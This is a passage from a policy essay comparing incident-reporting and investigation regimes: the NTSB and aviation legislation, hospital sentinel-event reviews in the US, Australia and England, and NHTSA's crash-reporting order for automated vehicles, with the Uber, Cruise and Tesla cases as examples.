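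House leaders preferred their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 recommendations. The NTSB (2026) disagreed, telling the bill's sponsors in a letter of 26 February that many key provisions fell short and that it could not support the bill. The sponsors rewrote it with the board's help, and by late March the board accepted that the new version would address the recommendations once agencies had carried it out (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). The House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10 (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *House Overwhelmingly Approves ALERT Act to Provide Comprehensive Safety Response*, 2026).

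The exchange shows how an independent board can influence legislation without the power to give orders. Because the NTSB had published exactly what it wanted, legislators could not easily pass a weaker bill and claim to have followed its advice.

The victims' families were less satisfied than the board. In PBS's *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*, they objected that negotiations and rule-making by agencies would create opportunities for delay, and asked for deadlines in the law itself. They had reason to worry, given how long ADS-B In had already been delayed. The two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained in July, six months after the board's vote, that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps.

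Negotiators settled the civilian rules in November but not the military ones (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a complete agreement on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The deal would stop the military from using its exemption for routine flights and require the FAA to review helicopter routes nationwide. At the time of the announcement, the negotiators expected to attach the deal to a large year-end package, but neither chamber had voted on the final text.

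If the agreement becomes law, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall almost seven years after the collision. But the agreement includes follow-up that the NTSB cannot order itself. Under the terms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), Congress's audit office would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, and the transport department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight.

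## Sentinel-event review in hospitals

Severe harm triggers a review in hospitals, as it does in transport, but hospitals usually investigate themselves and keep the results private, while transport boards are independent and publish their findings. The hospital record therefore gives some idea of what a severity threshold achieves without independence or publicity. Auditors have also compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' charts, which gives a second count of harmful events that is missing for most AI incidents.

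### What American hospitals must do

Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has had a policy on sentinel events since 1996. The home-care edition of its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient, does not result mainly from the patient's illness, and causes death, severe harm or permanent harm. This includes severe harm that is brief and permanent harm that is slight. Some events count regardless of harm, such as operating on the wrong part of the body or sending a baby home with the wrong family.

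The patient in the pharmacy example would probably qualify, because her condition was life-threatening and she needed constant monitoring. Under the policy, a hospital that is unsure whether an event qualifies should analyse it anyway, which is a sensible default because the hospital can't avoid the work by finding the definition unclear. But her hospital would be reviewing its own care, with no power to see the developer's logs. It could discover that an insulin order had vanished, and it might start phoning the supplier to confirm orders.

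The hospital has 45 business days, about nine weeks, to work out why the event happened and write a plan to prevent another. It must also tell the patient and family about the event. Joint Commission encourages the hospital to report the event but does not require it to. It keeps any analysis it receives confidential, removes identifying details and uses the combined data to write general safety alerts.

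A sentinel event does not affect a hospital's accreditation, but failing to respond to one properly can. Joint Commission also tells its inspectors not to search for sentinel events. In the terms of the economic models, a hospital risks little by reporting an event, but one that keeps quiet faces almost no chance of exposure and no penalty for its silence. Joint Commission notes that hospitals report the vast majority of the events it hears about, as one would expect if its inspectors aren't looking.

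Governments can be stricter. More than 30 US states have laws or policies on reporting a similar list of "serious reportable events", according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In the Australian state of Victoria, hospitals had three working days to notify a state agency of a sentinel event and another 30 to send it a root cause analysis, according to Safer Care Victoria's *Putting patient safety first* (2020).

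The Joint Commission will adopt the National Quality Forum's list of 28 events in January 2027, though reporting to the Commission will stay voluntary. Nine of the events count regardless of outcome, even if someone catches the mistake before it reaches the patient, so whether they meet the threshold no longer depends on luck. This approach requires knowing in advance which mistakes are dangerous, which is easier in surgery than in a new technology.

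### An operation on the wrong knee

Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient's left knee instead of the right. The unnecessary wound is small and heals within weeks, but the hospital must still analyse the error because wrong-site surgery is on the list of sentinel events.

The hospital puts together a team. At the New York teaching hospital in a study by Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, a typical team had six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved, and held one or two meetings. The team asks why the surgeon operated on the left knee, and then asks why about each answer:

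- The nurses had prepared the left knee because the day's operating list said "left".
- The list was wrong because a clerk had retyped it after a late change to the schedule.
- The surgeon had marked the right knee in ink, but a surgical drape covered the mark.
- The staff had paused to confirm the side before starting, as the rules required, but they checked it against the list instead of the signed consent form.

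The Joint Commission recommends identifying a cause behind every human error, so the analysis should continue past the surgeon's failure to check, to the list and the drape. Some critics consider even the name "root cause analysis" misleading. Peerally (2016) argues that it implies a single cause, and that techniques such as asking "why" five times tend to produce a simple story. In this case, a team that followed only the first chain of answers would end with the clerk and miss the drape.

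The team then chooses corrective actions. Joint Commission recommends using a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that puts actions that change the work itself above those that rely on people to remember or be careful.

| Action after the wrong-knee operation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Remind staff to check the side, and teach the case at a staff meeting | Weak |
| Change the checklist so that the surgeon reads the side aloud from the consent form | Intermediate |
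| Stop retyping the list, and have the software block any operation whose list and consent form disagree | Strong |

The policy requires only one action of intermediate strength or better. The new checklist would meet that requirement even if the clerk kept retyping the list.

The ranking predicts which actions will work, and it can be wrong. For example, if the consent form named the wrong knee, the software would approve the wrong operation, and staff who trusted the software might check less carefully.

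If the hospital has reported the event, it must then agree on follow-up with the Joint Commission. This often means tracking a measure, such as how often surgeons read the side from the consent form, for at least four months. Wrong-site operations themselves are too rare to use as the measure. Kellogg's hospital recorded nine in eight years. At that rate, a hospital that changed nothing would still have a nearly 70 per cent chance of going four months without another.

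### How much harm hospitals miss

None of this happens if the hospital never records the event. The best evidence on recording comes from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Reviewers examined the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The auditors then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events, and the hospitals answered for 293 of them.

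Every hospital that replied had a reporting system, but staff had entered only 40 of the events (14 per cent). Hospitals investigated 28 of those 40 and changed a policy after five. Unpreventable events and reports that hospitals withheld or lost may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Staff were no more likely to report the worst events than the rest. They reported only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. Staff did report every fall. A fall is obvious, but when a very ill patient dies from a drug's effects, the illness can appear to be the cause. A severity threshold works well for airliners partly because crashes are also obvious. If an AI system's mistakes are mixed in with failures that would have happened anyway, many serious ones may go unreported,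 as they did in the hospitals.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed 49 per cent of events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that the status of another 16 per cent was unclear. Even if hospitals missed all the unclear events, the share they missed fell from 86 to 65 per cent in ten years. This is probably real progress, although the second audit also counted events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reports.

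Hospitals did not always report the events they knew about to the authorities. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), covers the 94 events that hospitals had definitely captured. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. State rules alone covered eight, of which hospitals reported one. The other seven included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm.

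Hospitals had definitely captured about 35 per cent of the events in the second sample, and they reported a third of the captured events that they had to report. If they captured reportable events at the same rate as other events, the authorities heard about roughly 12 per cent of the events that hospitals had to report. The samples are small, so the true figure could be well above or below this. Still, anyone who judged hospital safety from mandatory reports would have seen only a small and probably unrepresentative fraction of the harm.

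The 2025 report recommended that government inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and learn from it. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented that November.

### Confusion and fear

Much of this underreporting seems to come from confusion about what counts as reportable. In the first audit, administrators said staff had probably not considered 62 per cent of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually did report. In the second audit, staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm.

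But these explanations may understate the role of fear, because administrators gave them during the first audit. An administrator is more likely to tell a federal auditor that a nurse misunderstood the rules than that she was afraid of her manager. A hospital can also benefit from narrow definitions of harm without anyone deciding to conceal anything.

Staff surveys suggest that fear is common. In the US health department's standard survey on safety culture, hospital workers say whether they feel that colleagues or managers hold their mistakes against them, and their answers have long been among the survey's least favourable results. Surveys like this can't show how many reports fear prevents, because staff may report despite feeling blamed, or feel safe but be too busy to report.

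Blame can also damage a review that does take place. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* describes a patient who lost a newly transplanted kidney after an error with a drug that prevents clotting. The furious surgeon complained to senior staff about the "incompetence" of those responsible. The hospital's patient safety officer tried to run a non-judgemental analysis but found it very difficult to keep the discussion focused. A rule that promises staff a fair review can do little when a powerful colleague has already blamed them.

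### Weak remedies and repeated events

Even completed reviews often recommend little. Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 root cause analyses from 2001 to 2008, and 196 of them proposed no solutions. The other 106 proposed 499 solutions. (The figure is 731 in the article's abstract but 499 in its results and table.) The most common solutions were training (20 per cent), process changes, and reminders to follow existing policy.

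In one case, surgical staff left a sponge inside a patient, although they are supposed to count sponges before closing the wound. The review team decided that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". It attributed the event to human error and proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

Australian reviews show the same pattern. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 sentinel-event reviews in Victoria between 2010 and 2015. They rated 8 per cent strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. Nearly three quarters of the reviews contained no strong recommendation.

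Little seems to have changed since then. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, graded recommendations from 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023. They rated 43 per cent weak and about 6 per cent strong. Nearly half of the contributing factors concerned people rather than equipment, tasks or the organisation, though the people category includes a patient's own medical condition.

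Events also recurred. Over the eight years, Kellogg's hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, or roughly one in 11,000 operations, given about 35,000 operations a year. Kellogg and colleagues blame the repeats on the quality of the solutions. They may be right, but the repeats don't prove it, because the study has no comparison hospital to show how many cases there might have been without the reviews. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites a Dutch survey in which most of the hospital executives responsible for patient safety also said that sentinel events recurred, which raises the same problem.

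None of the 11 studies in a 2023 review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers said that 84 per cent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better. Managers are not neutral judges of their own changes, but researchers who grade recommendations on paper don't observe the results. The studies provide strong evidence that hospitals favour easy remedies, but much weaker evidence about how many injuries those remedies prevent.

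The clearest drawback of keeping reviews private is that hospitals learn little from each other. Australian health services carry out about 1,600 investigations a year. Hibbert and Braithwaite write in *When patients are harmed in hospital, issues aren’t always fixed* that the findings tend to stay local, so several hospitals may investigate the same type of event separately. They want more independent and expert investigators, and want hospitals to share results as airlines do.

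### England loosens the link to severity

England used to require an investigation whenever an event crossed a threshold. Under its Serious Incident Framework of 2015, a hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, first reviewed a worrying event to decide whether it was a "serious incident". If it was, the trust had to investigate further, and in complex cases it had to produce a comprehensive report within 60 working days. An event could qualify because of the harm involved or because the trust expected to learn a great deal from it.

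NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in 2020 to replace its serious-incident framework, and completed it in 2022. The new framework abolished the serious-incident category. Trusts now choose most of their investigations according to local priorities and can respond to other events in simpler ways.

The main reason was that the old system produced many investigations but too little improvement. If ten patients in a trust broke a hip in similar falls, ten investigations might all recommend reminding nurses to watch frail patients. Under the new rules, the trust could investigate two falls thoroughly and use the time saved to change the beds and floors. Hibbert and colleagues had similarly suggested that the time spent on repeated investigations in Victoria might be better spent analysing existing information together.

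The 2022 framework kept some mandatory triggers. Trusts still had to investigate "never events", preventable errors on a national list that includes wrong-site surgery, so the wrong-knee operation would have qualified. They also had to investigate deaths more likely than not due to problems in care, and refer certain other cases, such as killings by mental health patients, to specialist bodies.

A weakness of the rule on deaths is that someone must judge whether poor care probably caused a death before the investigation that would establish this, and the trust that provided the care usually makes the initial judgement. A threshold based on harm alone leads to more unnecessary investigations, but it gives a trust less opportunity to clear itself at the start.

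In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) evaluated the change at one large mental health trust. They compared seven reports from the last year of the old system with seven from the new one, and scored each report from 0 to 2 on several aspects of quality.

| Measure | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations completed in a year | 28 | 7 |
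| Involving the people affected | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Investigating the whole system | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Quality of recommendations | 1.0 | 1.86 |
| Average score | 1.09 | 1.73 |

The trust completed a quarter as many investigations and wrote better reports. The new reports contained about 19 recommendations each, up from eight. But under both systems, most recommendations were administrative controls, the weakest category. One new report advised that "Professionals should demonstrate in‐depth professional curiosity". The number of proposed changes to the physical environment fell from two to none.

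The study covered only 14 reports from one trust, so results could easily differ elsewhere. The scoring also rewards the approach that the new framework promotes, so some of the improvement may just mean that investigators followed the new instructions. The higher score for recommendations seems at odds with the finding that most of them were weak. The study did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Researchers could test this by comparing trusts that changed early with those that changed later, using chart audits like the American ones.

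England's experience is a good argument against requiring a full investigation of every severe event when many are alike. It gives less support for letting the organisation under review choose which events to investigate. The first severe failures of a new AI system are also less likely to be alike than repeated hip fractures at an NHS trust.

### Protecting what witnesses say

England also has a national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which is independent of the hospitals it examines and chooses what to investigate. *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?*, a 2024 study of HSSIB's predecessor, sets out the case for such a body. Hospitals' own reporting systems focus on local causes, regulators focus on whether organisations comply with standards, and public inquiries are too slow and expensive for routine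 use.

The Health and Care Act 2022 gives HSSIB's witnesses much stronger protection than the NTSB's have. HSSIB publishes a report but, with limited exceptions, may not disclose interviews, notes or other unpublished material from an investigation. It can disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to future investigations and patient safety.

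Patients' groups objected to this "safe space" because families could lose access to the truth. Suppose a nurse tells HSSIB that a manager told staff to silence an alarm. The published report might recommend better alarms without mentioning the instruction. The daughter of a patient who died could not obtain the interview, and she might never learn why the alarm was silenced if the nurse told nobody else.

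Defenders of the protection usually reply that it covers what HSSIB collects and does not remove the original evidence. The daughter can still ask the hospital for her father's medical records, and the hospital has its own duty to tell her what went wrong. A coroner or a court can question the nurse directly. If the nurse would have kept quiet without protection, the daughter has lost nothing, and other patients may get safer alarms.

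This reply is convincing if most protected statements would never have been made without the protection. If the nurse would have spoken openly anyway, the law has kept the statement from the family for no benefit. Both kinds of witness probably exist, but no one knows in what proportion.

Experience with a 2005 US law suggests that protecting information is not enough on its own. The law shields information that hospitals give to patient safety organisations, which analyse it and advise the hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short in spreading lessons nationally. HSSIB at least publishes its findings, so other hospitals can act on them even though they can't read the interviews.

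HSSIB has begun to apply this approach to AI. In September 2026 a national commission published recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, who welcomed the recommendations and said that no single organisation could manage the safety of AI. She wanted developers, hospitals and regulators to share the work, with clear accountability, and patients to have easy ways to raise concerns.

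Benneyworth also said that HSSIB had recently launched an investigation into the use in hospitals of ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. She called it an example of AI whose use was accelerating while its safety implications were "not fully understood". In her statement, she did not mention a death or serious injury that prompted the investigation. If HSSIB could investigate only after severe harm, it would have had to wait until someone traced an injury to the software.

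## Automated-vehicle crash reports and inquiries

Tracing harm to software is easier on a road than in a hospital, because a crash is hard to miss and the car often records what its software was doing. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The rule, called the Standing General Order, sets one of the few severity thresholds for AI that have produced several years of data.

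### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the companies NHTSA has named, now 106, so car owners have no duty to report.

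A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the result was serious enough. For both technologies, a crash is serious enough if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month.

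These criteria leave much less room for argument than materiality does in securities law, because it is clear whether an air bag has deployed. The 30-second rule prevents a company from omitting a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control just before impact. The deadline runs from the first allegation, which can be a customer's complaint or a news story, even if the company doubts it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

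Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative, which NHTSA still sees in full, matters most because it is where the company describes what happened before, during and after the crash. Without it, the public may learn that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian on a dry road in October, but not why.

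Companies must report crashes that cross the threshold, but a report doesn't automatically trigger an investigation. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, and it chooses which ones to follow up.

### How the thresholds moved

NHTSA has loosened the order twice. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) explains that the original version of June 2021 gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day. An amendment that August changed how companies filed reports, but not which crashes they had to report. NHTSA (2021) then decided to allow five days to report crashes in which the worst result was a tow or an air bag deployment, and made this change in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

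| In force from | Death, hospital or vulnerable road user | Tow-away or air bag only | Other crashes of automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | Monthly |
| May 2023 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | Monthly |
| June 2025 | 5 days, and a vulnerable road user counts only if struck | 5 days, but no tow-away reports for Level 2 | Monthly, but not minor damage when another vehicle hit the car |

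NHTSA had a good reason to drop the one-day deadline. It required companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, though the agency often didn't begin its follow-up until several days later.

The other 2025 changes lose more information. Suppose a car using Level 2 software swerves around a cyclist and hits a parked van, but no air bag goes off and nobody needs a hospital. Under the 2023 version, the maker had to report this within one day because the cyclist had influenced the driving. The maker no longer has to report it, although a swerve like that could easily have killed someone.

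NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a report in months when they had nothing to add. The old rule produced many empty forms, but it meant that a company had to sign a false statement to hide a minor robotaxi crash, which it can now do by not filing. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

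In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was while it plans a permanent regulation. Its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, rejects proposals to require companies to report near misses and miles driven and to have their reports independently verified, mainly because of the burden on companies. NHTSA adds that verifying facts first would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a reasonable objection to checking every report before filing, but not to auditing a sample afterwards.

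### What the counts cannot show

Newspapers often use the order's data to rank companies, but NHTSA warns against this. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 40 crashes in a year and another reports ten. If the first drove 20 million miles and the second drove two million, the second crashed two and a half times as often per mile. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the public has to find it elsewhere to calculate these rates, though NHTSA can request it when it investigates. The argument that reporting mileage would be a burden is weak for robotaxi operators, who know how far each of their cars has driven, and stronger for companies whose customers own the cars.

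Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose cars transmit data whenever an air bag goes off may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch. Companies must report new information they receive but need not look for it. The order therefore gives carmakers a small reason not to install better recorders, the same problem of deliberate ignorance that economists found in pollution audits.

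Not every reported crash is a software failure. The count includes crashes in which another driver hit a robotaxi or the car's own driver overrode the system. When the reporting rules changed in June 2025, some kinds of crash also dropped out of the data even though they had not become rarer. The reports are useful for finding cases to investigate, which is their purpose according to NHTSA, but they are a poor measure of whether automated driving is getting safer.

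### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, three years before the order, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each new classification erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

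The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of test drivers and failure to guard against drivers trusting the software too much. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, and it had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk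 and that Arizona had supervised testing too loosely.

The board made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it. It asked the association of state vehicle regulators to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system.

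Uber had applied lessons from the crash before the board voted. It put a second person back in its test cars, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. But in 2020 it agreed to sell its whole self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora. The board's main recommendation for the rest of the industry was to require self-assessments before testing, which federal regulators at NHTSA left voluntary. When NHTSA did impose a duty in 2021, it required reports after crashes instead.

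Other developers may have learned from the crash without being told to. An industry consortium published guidance on choosing, training and supervising test drivers in November 2019, the same month as the board's vote. That was too early for the guidance to be a response to the final report, but it may well have been a response to the crash.

Prosecutors took a narrower view than the NTSB. They decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Without the NTSB's report, the official record would have been mostly about Vasquez's phone use.

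### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, while the order was in force, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty car operated by Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

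Cruise was not obviously at fault for the first part of the incident, but it was for the second. The fullest public account of what Cruise told people is a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. The report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October 2023.

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise conveyed |
|---|---|---|
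| 3 October | Journalists | The other driver's role and the braking, with video that ended before the dragging |
| 3 October | NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the mayor's office | Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video but did not mention the dragging |
| First half of October | NHTSA | The one-day report and the ten-day update, both without the dragging |
| 13 October | Department of Motor Vehicles | The full video, after the department asked for it |
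| 19 October | California Public Utilities Commission | The full video |
| November | NHTSA | A further report that included the dragging |

Cruise's managers had decided to let the video "speak for itself", according to Quinn Emanuel. In at least some of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The Department of Motor Vehicles disputed that Cruise had shown it the whole video that day. It said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

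Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view. In a November 2024 deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. Cruise had an interest in both accounts, since it was paying the law firm and the agreement let it avoid a trial. Still, the two accounts agree on what Cruise left out and disagree mainly about why.

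The rest of the official response dealt with Cruise's software and its reporting. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. It settled with the utilities commission for $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed with NHTSA to pay $1.5 million, report in more detail and submit a plan to improve its compliance. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so Cruise, like Uber, soon had no robotaxi operation in which to apply the lessons.

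### Did the duty to report make Cruise less frank?

Cruise met its deadlines, talked to the regulator within a day and described the crash, but left out the most damaging fact. This looks like defensive disclosure, but Cruise reported less than the rule required, so the case does not prove that mandatory reporting teaches companies to disclose defensively.

But no law required Cruise to brief journalists, and the account it gave them also left out the dragging. The company apparently wanted to protect its reputation whether or not it had to file a report. There is little reason to think it would have volunteered the dragging without a reporting order.

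The video and a conversation between two agencies exposed the omission, months before Cruise was penalized for incomplete reports. Because of the order, officials had a written statement from Cruise to compare with the video. If Cruise had only been vague in a meeting, proving that it had withheld something would have been much harder.

It is also unclear whether the fines will deter the next company. They totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of General Motors' restructuring costs at Cruise. The suspended permits probably hurt Cruise far more, but the state suspended them partly because it judged the cars unsafe, so we can't tell how much of the damage Cruise would have avoided by being frank on the first morning. A company in the same position might still decide that telling the truth would hurt it more than risking being caught.

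The Cruise case shows that a one-day deadline and a large maximum penalty don't guarantee a complete report, and that a second source of evidence can reveal what is missing. We can't infer from this one case how often companies leave out such facts, because the public hears only about omissions that are discovered. We also can't tell whether Cruise was unusually evasive or just unusually unlucky that there was a video and that two agencies talked to each other.

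We would learn more if someone checked a random sample of crash narratives against the cars' video and data, as American auditors checked hospitals' incident reports against patients' charts. NHTSA says it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints to make sure that companies report the crashes they should, but this wouldn't reliably find facts left out of a report, as they were in Cruise's. If the audit showed that omissions became rarer after the Cruise settlements, that would be decent evidence that penalties work.

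### The Tesla in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove through the front of Martha Avila's home in Katy, near Houston, and killed Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he was using Full Self-Driving. Tesla published its own account of the crash four days later, and prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site.

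The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from 15 July, supports part of each account. The driver had turned the system on, as he said. But data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going more than 70 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 30. Because the system was on, this counts as a fatal Level 2 crash under NHTSA's order and will be listed with crashes that the software caused.

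*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, drew the natural conclusion from the data. The NTSB has not gone that far, and says that every aspect of the crash is still under investigation. The data show that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. He may have mistaken one pedal for the other, or expected the car to stop itself. Investigators could also ask whether the software should let a driver floor the accelerator towards a house at the end of a street. After the Tempe crash, a report that examined only the driver's actions would have missed most of what Uber needed to change.

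The driver is the best person to explain what he was thinking, but he is facing a manslaughter charge, and US law does not keep what he tells the NTSB from prosecutors. A good lawyer would tell him to say nothing. Protecting his testimony could matter a great deal here, though it would be hard to defend to Avila's family.

Early accounts of such crashes are often wrong. After two men died in a Tesla in Spring, Texas, in 2021, the local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) examined the steering wheel and the car's data recorder, and found that both front seats had been occupied. In both Texas cases, the independent investigation reduced suspicion of the software. Such findings help Tesla in a way that its own statements could not, which gives companies with a good case some reason to want a board like the NTSB.

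Companies under investigation can still publish their own account first. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation in California for publishing information while the inquiry was under way. Tesla is a party again in the Katy case, and the final report is due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. Tesla will have updated its software many times by then.

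### Dangerous driving without a crash

Some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 would not have met the order's threshold. In January the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Nobody had been hurt, so a rule based on injury would not have required an investigation, even though a child could have stepped out from behind a bus and been hit. The NTSB can choose which road cases to investigate, and that discretion worked well here.

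In July the head of NHTSA complained of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a patient may die even if the car hits nothing. There would be no crash to report, and the death would probably be attributed to a medical cause, such as a heart attack.

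NHTSA relies on complaints and news stories to find such cases. Condon describes an investigation the agency opened in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving software. These led to more than a dozen crashes and fires, so most of them may not have caused a crash. The agency can evidently investigate incidents below its own reporting threshold, but which ones it finds depends on who happens to complain. This makes its refusal to collect reports of near misses harder to defend, at least for robotaxis, because their operators could search their own recordings for every encounter with a stopped school bus.

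Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is also working on rules for how automated vehicles must behave on the road. If a federal rule prohibited automated vehicles from passing a stopped school bus, regulators could treat doing so as a failure whether or not anyone was in the way.

### Inspectors in Britain

Britain has chosen to set up investigators before it has many automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors for incidents involving vehicles the government has authorised to drive themselves. Their job is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions.

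The inspectors can choose what to investigate, so they could take up a case like the Austin school buses, but they could also decline an embarrassing one. The transport secretary appoints them and is responsible for authorising the vehicles, so an inspector may have to report that the department approved a car it should have rejected. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid this conflict.

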